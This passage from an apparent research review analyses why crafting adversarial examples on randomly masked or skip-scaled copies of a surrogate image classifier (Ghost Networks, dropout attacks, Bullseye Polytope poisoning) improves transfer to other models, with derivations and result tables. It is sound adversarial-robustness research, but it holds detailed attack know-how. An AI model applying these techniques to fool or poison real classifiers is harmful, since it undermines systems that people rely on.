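With a single mask, $L_\alpha$ is just that mask's loss, whatever $\alpha$ is. An attack with one mask per step therefore follows the average loss, even if the attacker wants the loss of the average prediction. Li and Gal explain that random sampling is unbiased for the average loss but biased for the other losses in the family, because those take the logarithm after averaging. If half of all masks give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the true loss of the average prediction is 0.693. Estimates from one mask average 1.204 and estimates from two masks average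 0.949, so the bias shrinks as the attacker draws more masks.

At low drop rates, the choice between the average loss and the loss of the average prediction may matter little at first, because most sub-networks agree. If two sub-networks give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.602 and the loss of the average is 0.598. The gap can grow during the attack if some sub-networks are fooled before others.

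### How many masks per step

With enough computation for 30 gradients, an attacker could take 30 steps with one mask each or ten steps with three masks each. Taking more steps gives more chances to correct the direction, while using more masks per step makes each direction more reliable.

*Bullseye Polytope* compared three dropout draws with one in data poisoning, where the attacker slips altered but correctly labelled images into the data used to adapt an existing model to a new task. In the main tests, the attacker used 12 surrogate models with dropout on to craft five altered photographs of ships, meant to make the adapted model label a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The eight models under attack had no dropout in training or testing, and four of them had designs not found among the surrogates.

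The baseline was an older attack, Convex Polytope. After 1,500 steps, the new attack's average success rate was 18.25 percentage points above the baseline with one draw per step and 26.75 points above it with three. The 8.5% gain mentioned earlier is the difference between these two margins, so it is in percentage points. Crafting time rose from 15 to 98 minutes.

A fourth and fifth draw added little. In an easier setting, where the victim retrained only the final layer, increasing the draws from three to five raised the attack's lead over the baseline from 7.44 to 8.38 points, averaged over the course of the attack. Convex Polytope gained nothing from extra draws, so the benefit depends on the loss as well as the masks.

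These results are weak evidence about adversarial examples. Both versions ran for the same number of steps, so the one with three draws used more computation, and longer runs with one draw might have closed some of the gap. Extra draws also changed the objective. The attack averages an altered image's features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final classification, and then measures how far this average is from the frog's features. For a single altered image, with the frog's features $c$ held fixed, the expected squared distance over $R$ draws is

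$$\mathbb{E} \left\| \bar{\phi}_R - c \right\|^2 = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\phi] - c \right\|^2 + \frac{V}{R}$$

Here $\phi$ is the altered image's feature vector under a random mask, $\bar{\phi}_R$ is its average over $R$ draws, and $V$ is its total variance across masks. With one draw, the attacker also has to find an image whose features vary little between masks, but that part of the objective is a third as large with three draws. The extra success could come from the easier objective, the steadier gradient or both. In an attack that averages losses, extra masks make the gradient steadier without changing the objective.

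### Surrogates trained without dropout

Most dropout attacks fail the first condition for the Bayesian interpretation. In the Ghost Networks attack, for example, Li and colleagues added the dropout layers only after training. The weights were not trained with the masks, so there is no reason to think the sub-networks approximate samples from a posterior.

Their Inception-v3 lost about 10% of its accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.006. The network in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, which was trained with dropout, was most accurate at rates roughly 13 to 30 times higher. The two networks do different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a network tolerates dropout masks much better after training with them.

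The averaging argument holds without this training, because the expected loss $F$ is well defined for any trained network and any random masks, and a single mask gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The attacker only has to give up the claim that the sub-networks are plausible alternative explanations of the training data. *Bullseye Polytope* comes closer to the Bayesian conditions because its surrogates were trained with dropout, at rates from 0.2 to 0.3.

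### Does Monte Carlo dropout sample a posterior?

Even when a network meets the conditions, researchers disagree about whether its masks approximate a posterior. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tried Monte Carlo dropout on twenty noisy data points with a gap in the middle. The average prediction went far outside the range of the data inside the gap, and the uncertainty almost vanished where there was data, despite the noise. They blamed the first problem on dropout because it "only perturbs locally from a single neural network fit". They said the second was not necessarily a failure to approximate a Gaussian process, since other models that assume the same noise level everywhere could share it.

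Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later made a more formal objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They proved that duplicating the training data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average over examples, and copying every example doesn't change the average, so the trained weights stay the same. The drop rate also stays the same because the user sets it. But a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. For example, 1,000 heads in 2,000 coin flips are much better evidence of a fair coin than 10 heads in 20. They call their result "somewhat contrived", since real data sets don't grow by exact copying, but the point about the fixed drop rate is general.

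Defenders of the Bayesian interpretation accept that point and treat it as a reason to tune the rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue that the drop rate should fall towards zero as data accumulates, and they introduce a version of dropout that learns the rate during training. On synthetic data, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 in every layer with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Attackers instead tune the rate based on the surrogate's accuracy or the attack's success, so the spread of their sub-networks needn't reflect the uncertainty left by the training data.

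Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, go further and call the approximation "essentially non-Bayesian". In one test, they generated data from a known model with ten weights and fitted it with dropout. Ten weights allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masks, so the fitted distribution contained 1,024 possible models. The true model was not among them, so it had zero probability.

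That objection is weak on its own, because any finite collection of networks, including separately trained ones, almost certainly leaves out the exact true model. Their more serious objection is that one set of trained weights fixes the location of every sub-network, since each mask sets some of those weights to zero. Dropout therefore produces a distribution with many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and the positions of the peaks don't reflect what the data left uncertain. They suggest treating dropout as a different model that assumes in advance that many weights are zero.

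*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) supports the critics on small problems. It fitted several models to a wavy curve with a gap in the training data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but Monte Carlo dropout gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from several random starting points brought the result closer to the two Bayesian models. Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and artificial data, and they say more experiments would be needed to reject the method fully.

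A dropout attack needs sub-networks that differ in ways that matter for the target, whether or not they are samples from a posterior, so how much they differ matters more here than the dispute over Bayesian statistics. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) sampled variants of trained image classifiers with dropout and three other methods, and compared them with networks trained from new random starting weights. It measured diversity as the share of images on which two networks gave different labels, adjusted for accuracy because less accurate networks disagree more often by making mistakes.

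The dropout samples stayed close to the network they came from, while separately trained networks reached different solutions. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks were more diverse than samples from any of the four sampling methods. This held on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. The gap widened with harder tasks and stronger networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still uses this finding to explain why ensembles of separately trained networks outperform methods that sample around one solution.

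Fort and colleagues varied the drop rate at random instead of using the training rate, which makes their samples more like an attacker's than standard Monte Carlo dropout samples are. But they compared predicted labels, while an attack depends on gradients. Two sub-networks can label every unaltered image the same way and still have gradients that point in different directions.

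## Why would attacking random sub-networks help an attack transfer?

There are three main explanations. Changing the mask at every step may keep the attack from overfitting to one surrogate. Averaging over masks may smooth the loss that the attack follows. The sub-networks together may also resemble the unknown target more closely than the surrogate does alone. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be right.

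### Less overfitting to one surrogate

Zhong and Deng use dropout to reduce overfitting, and say that the growing number of sub-networks has an "ensemble-like" effect. A change to the image that works through only a few units fails whenever a dropout mask removes them. Over many steps, the attack should therefore favour changes that work through many units.

An attack can depend heavily on the surrogate's particular weights. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) crafted images on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another from a separate training run. With perturbations limited to 4/255, plain I-FGSM fooled the second network only 45.3% of the time. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and found noticeably different transfer.

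Su and colleagues looked for this dependence directly. For each adversarial image, they removed the 0.5% of ResNet-50's weights that mattered most to the attack. Success on ResNet-50 itself fell from 98.2% to 16.0% for an attack with input diversity, but only to 64.5% for their own attack, which uses random weight masks. Removing the 0.5% that mattered least had almost no effect.

This shows that ordinary attacks rely on a few weights, but it is weaker evidence that this reliance prevents transfer. An attack crafted under random masks should still work when weights are removed, whether or not it transfers. Su and colleagues also tried masking the most important weights while crafting, which should help if over-reliance were the only problem. The resulting attack did no better on other models than the same attack without masks, whatever proportion of weights they tried masking. They think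 the surrogate loses too much of its ability without those weights.

### How masks change the loss

The smoothing explanation starts from the expected loss over dropout masks. For small drop rates, a Taylor expansion shows how this expected loss differs from the ordinary loss.

Let $\theta_i$ be the surrogate's weights, $q$ the drop rate and $J(\theta)$ the loss on a given image. With rescaling, a mask changes weight $i$ by

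$$\Delta_i = \begin{cases} -\theta_i & \text{with probability } q \\ \dfrac{q}{1-q}\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

The average change is $-q\theta_i + q\theta_i = 0$, and the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2] = q\,\theta_i^2 + (1-q)\frac{q^2}{(1-q)^2}\,\theta_i^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}\,\theta_i^2$$

Write $g_i$ for the first derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ for the second derivative with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. To second order,

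$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta + \Delta)] \approx J(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \Delta_j]$$

The first-order term vanishes because each average change is zero. The terms with $i \neq j$ vanish too, because the masks on different weights are independent. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta + \Delta)] \approx J(\theta) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)} \sum_i H_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$$

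At $q = 0.05$ the factor in front of the sum is about 0.026. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) uses the same argument for training, with masks on units instead of weights.

The added term depends on curvature. If $H_{ii}$ is large and positive, the loss rises sharply when weight $i$ moves in either direction. This counts against an image in a targeted attack, which lowers the loss, so the attack produces an image that keeps the attacker's chosen label when the weights change. An untargeted attack raises the loss, so positive curvature helps and only negative curvature counts against an image. In both cases the masks favour images that stay adversarial on average as the weights vary, which is not quite the same as favouring a flat loss.

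$H_{ii}$ can also be negative, and then the term is not a penalty even in a targeted attack. Wei and colleagues split the curvature into two parts, one of which is never negative with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The other comes from the curvature of the network's outputs and can have either sign. They leave this second part out of their training penalty, partly because it makes a poor regulariser, but an attack under real masks includes both.

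### The problem with leaving out the rescaling

Su and colleagues argue that random weight masks are equivalent to a penalty on the importance of each weight, which they define as $H_{ii}\theta_i^2$. However, their masks don't rescale the weights that remain. Each weight then changes by $-\theta_i$ with probability $q$ and otherwise stays the same, so its average change is $-q\theta_i$. Keeping only terms proportional to $q$,

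$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta + \Delta)] \approx J(\theta) - q\sum_i g_i\,\theta_i + \frac{q}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$$

The derivation drops the middle term on the grounds that $q$ is small, so the average change is close to zero. But the importance term is also proportional to $q$, so a small $q$ doesn't make the middle term negligible relative to it.

An example with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose $\theta = 1$ and $J(\theta) = \theta^2$, so that $g = 2$ and $H = 2$. At a drop rate of 0.05:

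| Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No mask | 1.000 |
| Mask without rescaling, exact | 0.950 |
| Su and colleagues' formula | 1.048 |
| Mask with rescaling, exact | 1.053 |
| Rescaled formula above | 1.053 |

Without rescaling, the mask lowers the expected loss, while the published formula has it rising. The claimed equivalence therefore needs the rescaling.

The missing term may affect the attack less than it affects the theory. The sum $\sum_i g_i \theta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes when all the masked weights grow by the same proportion. At a drop rate of 0.05, the attack in effect follows the loss of a surrogate whose masked weights are all 5% smaller, plus the curvature term. As with masked units that aren't rescaled, the sign step cancels the effect of this shrinking only if the gradient keeps its direction.

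Another problem with the penalty is that it disappears on ResNet-50, which Su and colleagues often use, because they attack the target label's logit directly. With batch normalisation in test mode, every operation in that network is linear or piecewise linear, so the logit is a piecewise linear function of any single weight. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, which makes every $H_{ii}$ zero. Masks can still change the expected logit by switching other units on or off, but an expansion around the unmasked weights misses this. Su and colleagues estimated importance from squared first derivatives, which needn't be zero. These points cast doubt on the explanation for the attack's success rates, but not on the rates themselves.

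### Does a flatter loss help?

The expansion concerns changes to the weights, while transfer depends on how the finished image does on another model. Gubri and colleagues connect the two by supposing that the target's loss surface is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's. If so, an image on a broad peak of the surrogate's loss should still have a high loss on the target, while an image on a narrow peak may not. A small change to the first layer's weights can also affect that layer's output much as a small change to the image would, so an image that tolerates one may tolerate the other. Gubri and colleagues found that adding random noise to the surrogate's weights led to adversarial examples in flatter regions of the loss.

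Attacks also tend to transfer better from flatter surrogates, whose loss rises more slowly as the weights move away from their trained values. *Going Further* (2023) tested seven training methods that make surrogates flatter, and all of them significantly improved transfer.

But flatness alone is not enough. Gubri and colleagues continued training a surrogate at a high learning rate and saved its weights at intervals. The saved networks had a flatter loss than the original, but attacking just one of them did not give the benefit of attacking the whole collection. A completely flat loss would be useless because it has no gradient to follow. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off in which changes that make a surrogate smoother can also make its gradients less like the target's.

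*Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It gives an upper bound on the difference between an adversarial image's loss on the surrogate and on the target. The bound has separate terms for how differently the models treat the original image, the size of the gradient at the adversarial image, and the second derivatives there. An image can have a small gradient but large second derivatives, so a small gradient alone doesn't guarantee a small bound. Because this is only an upper bound, a larger value does not prove that transfer is worse.

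Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe a related problem, in which the loss is flat close to the image but sharp just beyond. They argue that attacks which only look for small gradients nearby can settle in such places and overfit to the surrogate. Weight masks don't directly prevent this, because they vary the network rather than the image.

### A closer match to the target

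An attacker could also treat the target as a random draw from a population of possible models. The attack should then transfer well if the surrogates come from a similar population. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with flatness in a single bound.

Let $P_T$ be the population of targets and $P_S$ the population from which the attacker draws $K$ surrogates. Let $R_T(x^*)$ be the average attack loss on the targets, where lower is better for the attacker, and $\hat{R}_S$ the average over the $K$ surrogates. With high probability over the draw of surrogates,

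$$R_T(x^*) \le \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \hat{R}_S(x^* + v) + \frac{1}{c_1} D(P_T \,\|\, P_S) + c_2 r + C_K$$

The maximum is the highest average surrogate loss within a distance $\rho$ of the adversarial image. It is small only if both the image and nearby images fool the surrogates, so flatness here means flatness around the image. The term $D$ measures how differently the two populations respond to images that fool the surrogates, and $r$ is the highest surrogate loss such an image may have. A condition links the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The last term, $C_K$, covers the error from using only $K$ surrogates and shrinks as $K$ grows.

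The bound helps identify what matters, but its numerical value is rarely useful. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with $\rho$ equal to the limit on the perturbation, the leading part of $C_K$ is about 54 for ten surrogates. The attack loss in this kind of bound usually lies between 0 and 1, but $C_K$ falls below 1 only with more than 26,000 surrogates. A larger $\rho$ reduces $C_K$ but requires flatness over a wider area.

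The theory's assumptions only partly fit dropout. The surrogates must be independent draws from $P_S$, and random masks meet this requirement. The theory also assumes that all architectures fit into one shared space of weights, where each population has a smooth probability density, but a finite set of sub-networks has no such density. Standard measures of the difference between $P_S$ and $P_T$, such as the KL divergence, require $P_S$ to cover every model that $P_T$ might produce. A separately trained target will almost certainly not be among the surrogate's sub-networks, so the KL divergence is infinite.

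Zheng and colleagues' own measure can stay finite because it compares losses instead of weights. In its simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap between the two populations' average losses over the images considered. The bound is then that the average loss on the targets is at most the average loss on the surrogates plus $D$. This is true but hard to use, because the attacker cannot measure $D$.

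Drawing more masks reduces $C_K$ in the bound with little extra computation, but it leaves $D$ unchanged, because $D$ depends on the population and not on the number of draws. If a vision transformer has a weakness that no sub-network of ResNet-50 shares, more masks will not reveal it. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend mixing four kinds of surrogate: convolutional networks and transformer-like networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They also take several sets of weights from each. Dropout on one surrogate adds variety only within a single kind, and Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of self-ensembles such as Ghost Networks to limited diversity.

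### Variety against accuracy

Variety helps only if the sub-networks still recognise images. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, express the trade-off through an identity for the squared loss. If $f$ is a random model's output, $\bar{f}$ the average output and $y$ the correct answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f - y)^2\right] = (\bar{f} - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

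They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. An untargeted attacker wants a large total, so both parts help, but Yao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot maximise both at once.

The identity is limited as an account of dropout because it treats surrogates and targets as draws from the same population, an assumption Zheng and colleagues reject. A larger squared loss also does not necessarily mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the correct answer is +1 and any negative output is a mistake. If two models both output −0.1, both are wrong and their average loss is 1.21. If they output +1 and −1.2 instead, their average output is still −0.1 and their average loss doubles to 2.42, but only one model is wrong.

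The trade-off still predicts that transfer should first improve and then decline as the drop rate rises from zero. Transfer follows this pattern in Zhong and Deng's face recognition attacks and with Su and colleagues' weight masks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) applies dropout to surrogates in attacks on models that handle both images and text. It likewise found that moderate randomness, increased slowly during the attack, transferred best.

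All three explanations predict such a curve, so it does little to decide between them. Masking a few weights would also reduce overfitting and smooth the loss, and an attack would fail under any of the explanations once the sub-networks stopped working.

### Variety or plain noise?

Dropout also makes the gradient noisy, and noise alone might help an attack escape a poor solution. Gubri and colleagues tested this with two versions of a 50-step I-FGSM attack from ResNet-50. In one, they added normally distributed noise to the gradient. In the other, they added it to the surrogate's weights, drawing new noise at each step before computing the gradient.

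Adding noise to the gradient did not improve transfer to any of the eight targets at any standard deviation tested, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$. Adding noise to the weights improved transfer to all eight, by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points. The table shows success rates, in percent, for four of the targets at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The last row is the version of Ghost Networks that randomly rescales skip connections, not the one with dropout.

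| Attack from ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | 45.3 | 29.6 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Noise on the weights | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9 | 43.8 | 24.1 | 6.8 |

This is good evidence against plain noise as the cause. It also suggests that switching components off is not essential, since small random changes to all the weights gave most of the same benefit. But the weight noise only worked within a narrow range of sizes. Gubri and colleagues also recomputed the batch normalisation statistics for the altered networks, which dropout attacks normally don't do.

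Noise on the weights still reaches the image as noise in the gradient, but in a different pattern. If $e$ is a small random change to the weights and $A$ is the matrix of rates at which each gradient component changes with each weight, the gradient changes by about $Ae$. Pixels whose gradient depends strongly on the weights get more noise, and pixels whose gradients depend on the same weights get correlated noise. The weight noise could help the attack transfer through this pattern, by changing the average gradient, or both.

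Wei and colleagues separated the effects of dropout's noise and its changed loss during training. They trained language models with the gradient averaged over $k$ dropout masks per update, which reduces the noise without changing the expected loss. Performance on held-out text got worse as $k$ increased, and adding noise with the same pattern as dropout's restored it. Even at $k = 32$, the model overfitted less than one trained without dropout, so both the noise and the changed loss helped.

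The evidence from attacks points more towards the changed loss. Li and colleagues' standard ensembles, which average out much of the noise, still transferred better than the plain attack, and *Bullseye Polytope* did better with three draws per step than with one, although the extra draws also changed its objective. Wei and colleagues' method would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could draw two masks at each step and follow

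$$\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left( \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y; r^{(1)}) - \nabla_x J(x_t^*, y; r^{(2)}) \right)$$

The difference between gradients computed under two independent dropout masks averages to zero, and dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it the same covariance as the noise from a single mask. Adding this scaled difference to the plain gradient would give an attack with dropout's noise but the plain attack's average gradient. If this attack transferred as well as a dropout attack, the patterned noise would be enough to explain the benefit, but if it did no better than plain I-FGSM, the benefit would have to come from the change in the average gradient.

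## Does it improve transfer between image classifiers?

Dropout improved transfer in the original study, but later tests disagree, and few of them test dropout itself. Ghost Networks (Li et al., posted in 2018 and published at AAAI in April 2020) introduced the idea of crafting adversarial examples on randomly altered copies of one surrogate. The copies are called ghost networks because the attacker never trains or stores them. They improved transfer from all six surrogates, but only two of those used dropout.

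### Dropout and skip scaling

Li and colleagues inserted dropout into every block of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 after finding that the built-in dropout layers alone did not help. They report no figures for that finding, but it is plausible for Inception-v3, whose built-in dropout comes just before the final classification layer.

The other four surrogates were ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2. These are residual networks, in which each block computes a correction $F(x_l)$ and adds it to its own input $x_l$. The input reaches the addition through the skip connection. Li and colleagues multiplied it there by a random number:

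$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l \, x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1 - \Lambda, \, 1 + \Lambda]$$

In the ordinary network every $\lambda_l$ is 1. Skip scaling draws each one uniformly from a range around 1, and $\Lambda$ sets the width. Unlike dropout, skip scaling removes nothing from the network. It draws only one number per block, so a copy of ResNet-50 depends on 16 random numbers, while a dropout mask has an entry for every unit it might remove.

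Li and colleagues chose $\Lambda$ by the same rule as the drop rates, a loss of about 10% in accuracy. This gave 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.12 for ResNet-152 and 0.08 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Deeper ResNets need narrower ranges because the factors multiply along the chain of skip connections. Each factor has mean 1 and variance $\Lambda^2/3$, so the product over $n$ blocks has mean 1 and standard deviation

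$$\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{\Lambda^2}{3}\right)^n - 1}$$

The three ResNets have 16, 33 and 50 blocks, which gives standard deviations of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52. Overall randomness was therefore nearly the same across the networks when they lost similar accuracy.

The 10% rule suits a real attacker because it needs only the surrogate and some ordinary labelled images. However, it chooses the amount of randomness based on accuracy rather than transfer, so other amounts might have improved transfer more.

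### Do the copies differ enough?

Li and colleagues measured variety only on ResNet-50, and so only for skip scaling. They trained two more ResNet-50s from scratch and made three ghost networks from the first one. For each pair of networks, they compared the output probabilities $X$ and $Y$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the ImageNet validation set:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(X, Y) = H\left(\frac{X + Y}{2}\right) - \frac{H(X) + H(Y)}{2}$$

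Here $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. The divergence is 0 when two networks give identical probabilities and reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when their probabilities don't overlap. By this measure, the ghost networks differed from one another about as much as the separately trained networks did, or more.

Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks are more diverse than random variants of one network, which seems to conflict with this result, but they adjusted for accuracy. The ghost networks had lost about 10% of their accuracy, and extra mistakes increase the divergence, as do changes in confidence. If there are two classes and two networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they agree on the label but have a divergence of 0.06. Random scaling that only made a network less confident would therefore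 count as variety, even if it barely changed the direction of the gradients.

### The main results

Li and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all nine models in the study classified correctly. The nine were the six surrogates and three adversarially trained models, which had seen adversarial examples in training and were harder to fool. The attacks were untargeted, with $\epsilon = 8$ and ten steps of size 1. The table gives MI-FGSM success rates, in percent, averaged over the eight models other than the surrogate. The Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 columns show results for dropout, and the other columns show results for skip scaling.

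| Networks attacked | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 13.7 | 18.4 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| One ghost network throughout | 5.6 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| Ten, one per step | 17.6 | 22.4 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 26.8 |
| Ten, all at every step | 17.9 | 25.6 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 30.4 |
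| A hundred, ten new ones per step | 28.3 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 64.9 | 33.3 |

The attacks in the last two rows take ten times as much computation as the others.

Using dropout to change the network at every step raised the success rate by about four percentage points on both Inception models, with almost no extra computation. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because with 5,000 images the standard error of a success rate near 18% on one target is about half a percentage point. Using a hundred sub-networks roughly doubled the original success rate on both models.

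Skip scaling gave larger gains than dropout for the same computation, between 6.8 and 10.0 points. But images from the residual networks already transferred better without it, so the two methods were closer when gains are measured as a proportion of the starting rate, at 28% to 34% for skip scaling and 22% to 28% for dropout.

Using a single fixed ghost network made with dropout as the surrogate cut the success rate by about 60%, compared with 24% to 41% for one made with skip scaling, although both kinds had lost about the same accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how well a ghost network works as a surrogate. The 10% rule may have allowed too much dropout.

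The study doesn't compare the attack with a hundred networks to an attack on the original network with the same computation, which would have been a useful control. More steps of plain I-FGSM would probably not have helped, since its transfer declines with added steps, but the attacker could have used the extra computation for ten random transformations of the image per step. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because both attacks use ten networks per step. Drawing new networks at each step added 10.4 points on Inception-v3 and 11.8 on Inception-v4.

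With I-FGSM, going from ten copies of ResNet-152 to a hundred raised the success rate from 25.6% to 60.1%, while the other five surrogates gained between 1.5 and 10.1 points. The study does not explain this jump, so the result for a hundred copies needs some caution.

### One trained network or three?

Li and colleagues also tested whether ghost networks could replace separately trained ones. They used the three ResNet-50s from the variety test, again with skip scaling. Every attack in the next table uses MI-FGSM with three networks per step, so they all need the same amount of computation.

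| Networks attacked at each step | Different networks in all | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three separately trained networks | 3 | 46.8 |
| The same three ghost networks of one trained network | 3 | 37.2 |
| Three new ghost networks of one trained network | 30 | 52.5 |
| One new ghost network of each of three trained networks | 30 | 54.3 |

These averages cover all nine models, including ResNet-50 itself, which the attacks almost always fool. This makes them higher than the averages in the previous table. For instance, the original ResNet-50 alone scores 37.2% here, compared with 29.4% in that table.

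One trained network with 30 random copies beat three trained networks without copies by 5.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of different networks is essential and that training them independently is less necessary. The result supports this for an attacker with limited computation.

Three fixed ghost networks, however, did 9.6 points worse than three separately trained networks and no better than the original network alone. When the attack used 30 ghost networks, deriving them from three trained networks instead of one added only 1.8 points. But the three trained networks all had the same architecture, and surrogates with different architectures might have added more.

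### Adding ghost networks to an existing ensemble

Ghost networks also helped attacks that already used several architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of the six normally trained models together and used the sixth as the target. Ghost networks raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on every held-out model, by 7.0 to 12.5 points. The largest gain was on Inception-v4, from 66.6% to 79.2%. When Li and colleagues attacked all six and tested on the three adversarially trained models, the gains were 4.6 to 9.6 points.

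They then re-ran the winning attack from the NeurIPS 2017 contest, Dong and colleagues' MI-FGSM attack on eight networks, against the contest's three best defences. The attack drew its perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Adding ghost networks raised the average success rate from 33.57% to 39.59%. The rate rose by 9.1 and 7.8 points against two of the defences, but only from 13.6% to 14.8% against the third, which removes noise from an image before classifying it.

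Both tests combined dropout with skip scaling. In the contest ensemble, for example, the study applied dropout to the five Inception models and skip scaling to the three residual networks. The results show that random copies can strengthen an already strong ensemble, but not how much dropout contributed.

### Two conflicting re-tests of skip scaling

Later researchers mostly tested Ghost Networks in targeted attacks with $\epsilon = 16$. Untargeted attacks at that limit leave little room for improvement. Su and colleagues found that one recent attack already averaged 98.2% over 16 models.

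*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) added skip scaling to a 400-step attack from ResNet-50. The baseline already used momentum, input diversity and a method that makes the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The paper also tested its own method, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which looks for images whose close neighbours also fool the surrogate. The table gives targeted success rates in percent. DenseNet-121 is another convolutional network.

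| Attack from ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Baseline with ten image transformations per step | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Baseline with skip scaling | 85.9 | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| Baseline with RAP | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 |
| Baseline with skip scaling and RAP | 89.6 | 87.7 | 49.7 |

The second row comes close to the control missing from the original study. Using ten transformations per step takes about ten times the baseline's computation but added at most 4.1 points, while skip scaling added between 11.0 and 17.9 points with almost no extra computation. Varying the network therefore had an effect that more image transformations did not reproduce.

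In the last two rows, adding skip scaling to RAP raised success on Inception-v3 by 16.5 points, even though RAP already favours images in flat regions of the surrogate's loss. Either RAP doesn't do all the useful smoothing, or random copies help in ways that flatness around the image doesn't explain.

In Su and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, skip scaling seems to have made the attack worse. They combined skip scaling on ResNet-50 with a stronger form of input diversity, which resizes each transformed image back to its original dimensions. The combination averaged 29.7% over 16 targets, compared with 42.0% for the stronger input diversity alone.

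Both studies used 1,000 images from the same collection, the same perturbation limit and step size, and the same loss. Su and colleagues' baseline, with ordinary input diversity and no skip scaling, reached 77.3% on DenseNet-121, 64.6% on VGG-16 and 8.1% on Inception-v3, all within three points of the first row above. A general difference in code or models is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The choice of targets doesn't explain the conflict either, because Su and colleagues tested both attacks on the same 16 targets. Six were transformer-based models, which are hard to fool with examples crafted on ResNet-50. Including them lowers the averages but cannot by itself put one attack below the other.

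Differences in how the attacks used computation may explain some of the gap. Su and colleagues averaged five gradients per step in the attack without skip scaling, but used one random network per step in the attack with skip scaling. They gave the second attack more steps to compensate, but extra steps may be a poor substitute for steadier gradients, especially when both the image and the network vary at random.

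The scaling range is another possible cause. Li and colleagues chose 0.22 for a version of ResNet-50 that arranges the operations in each block differently from the standard PyTorch version. The setting worked for Qin and colleagues, who used the standard version, but the best range may depend on the rest of the attack. Testing several ranges, with and without the stronger input diversity, would help show whether the range is responsible.

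Gubri and colleagues' untargeted test also favoured skip scaling, so Su and colleagues' result is the exception so far. But all three re-tests attacked ResNet-50 with skip scaling, and none tested dropout.

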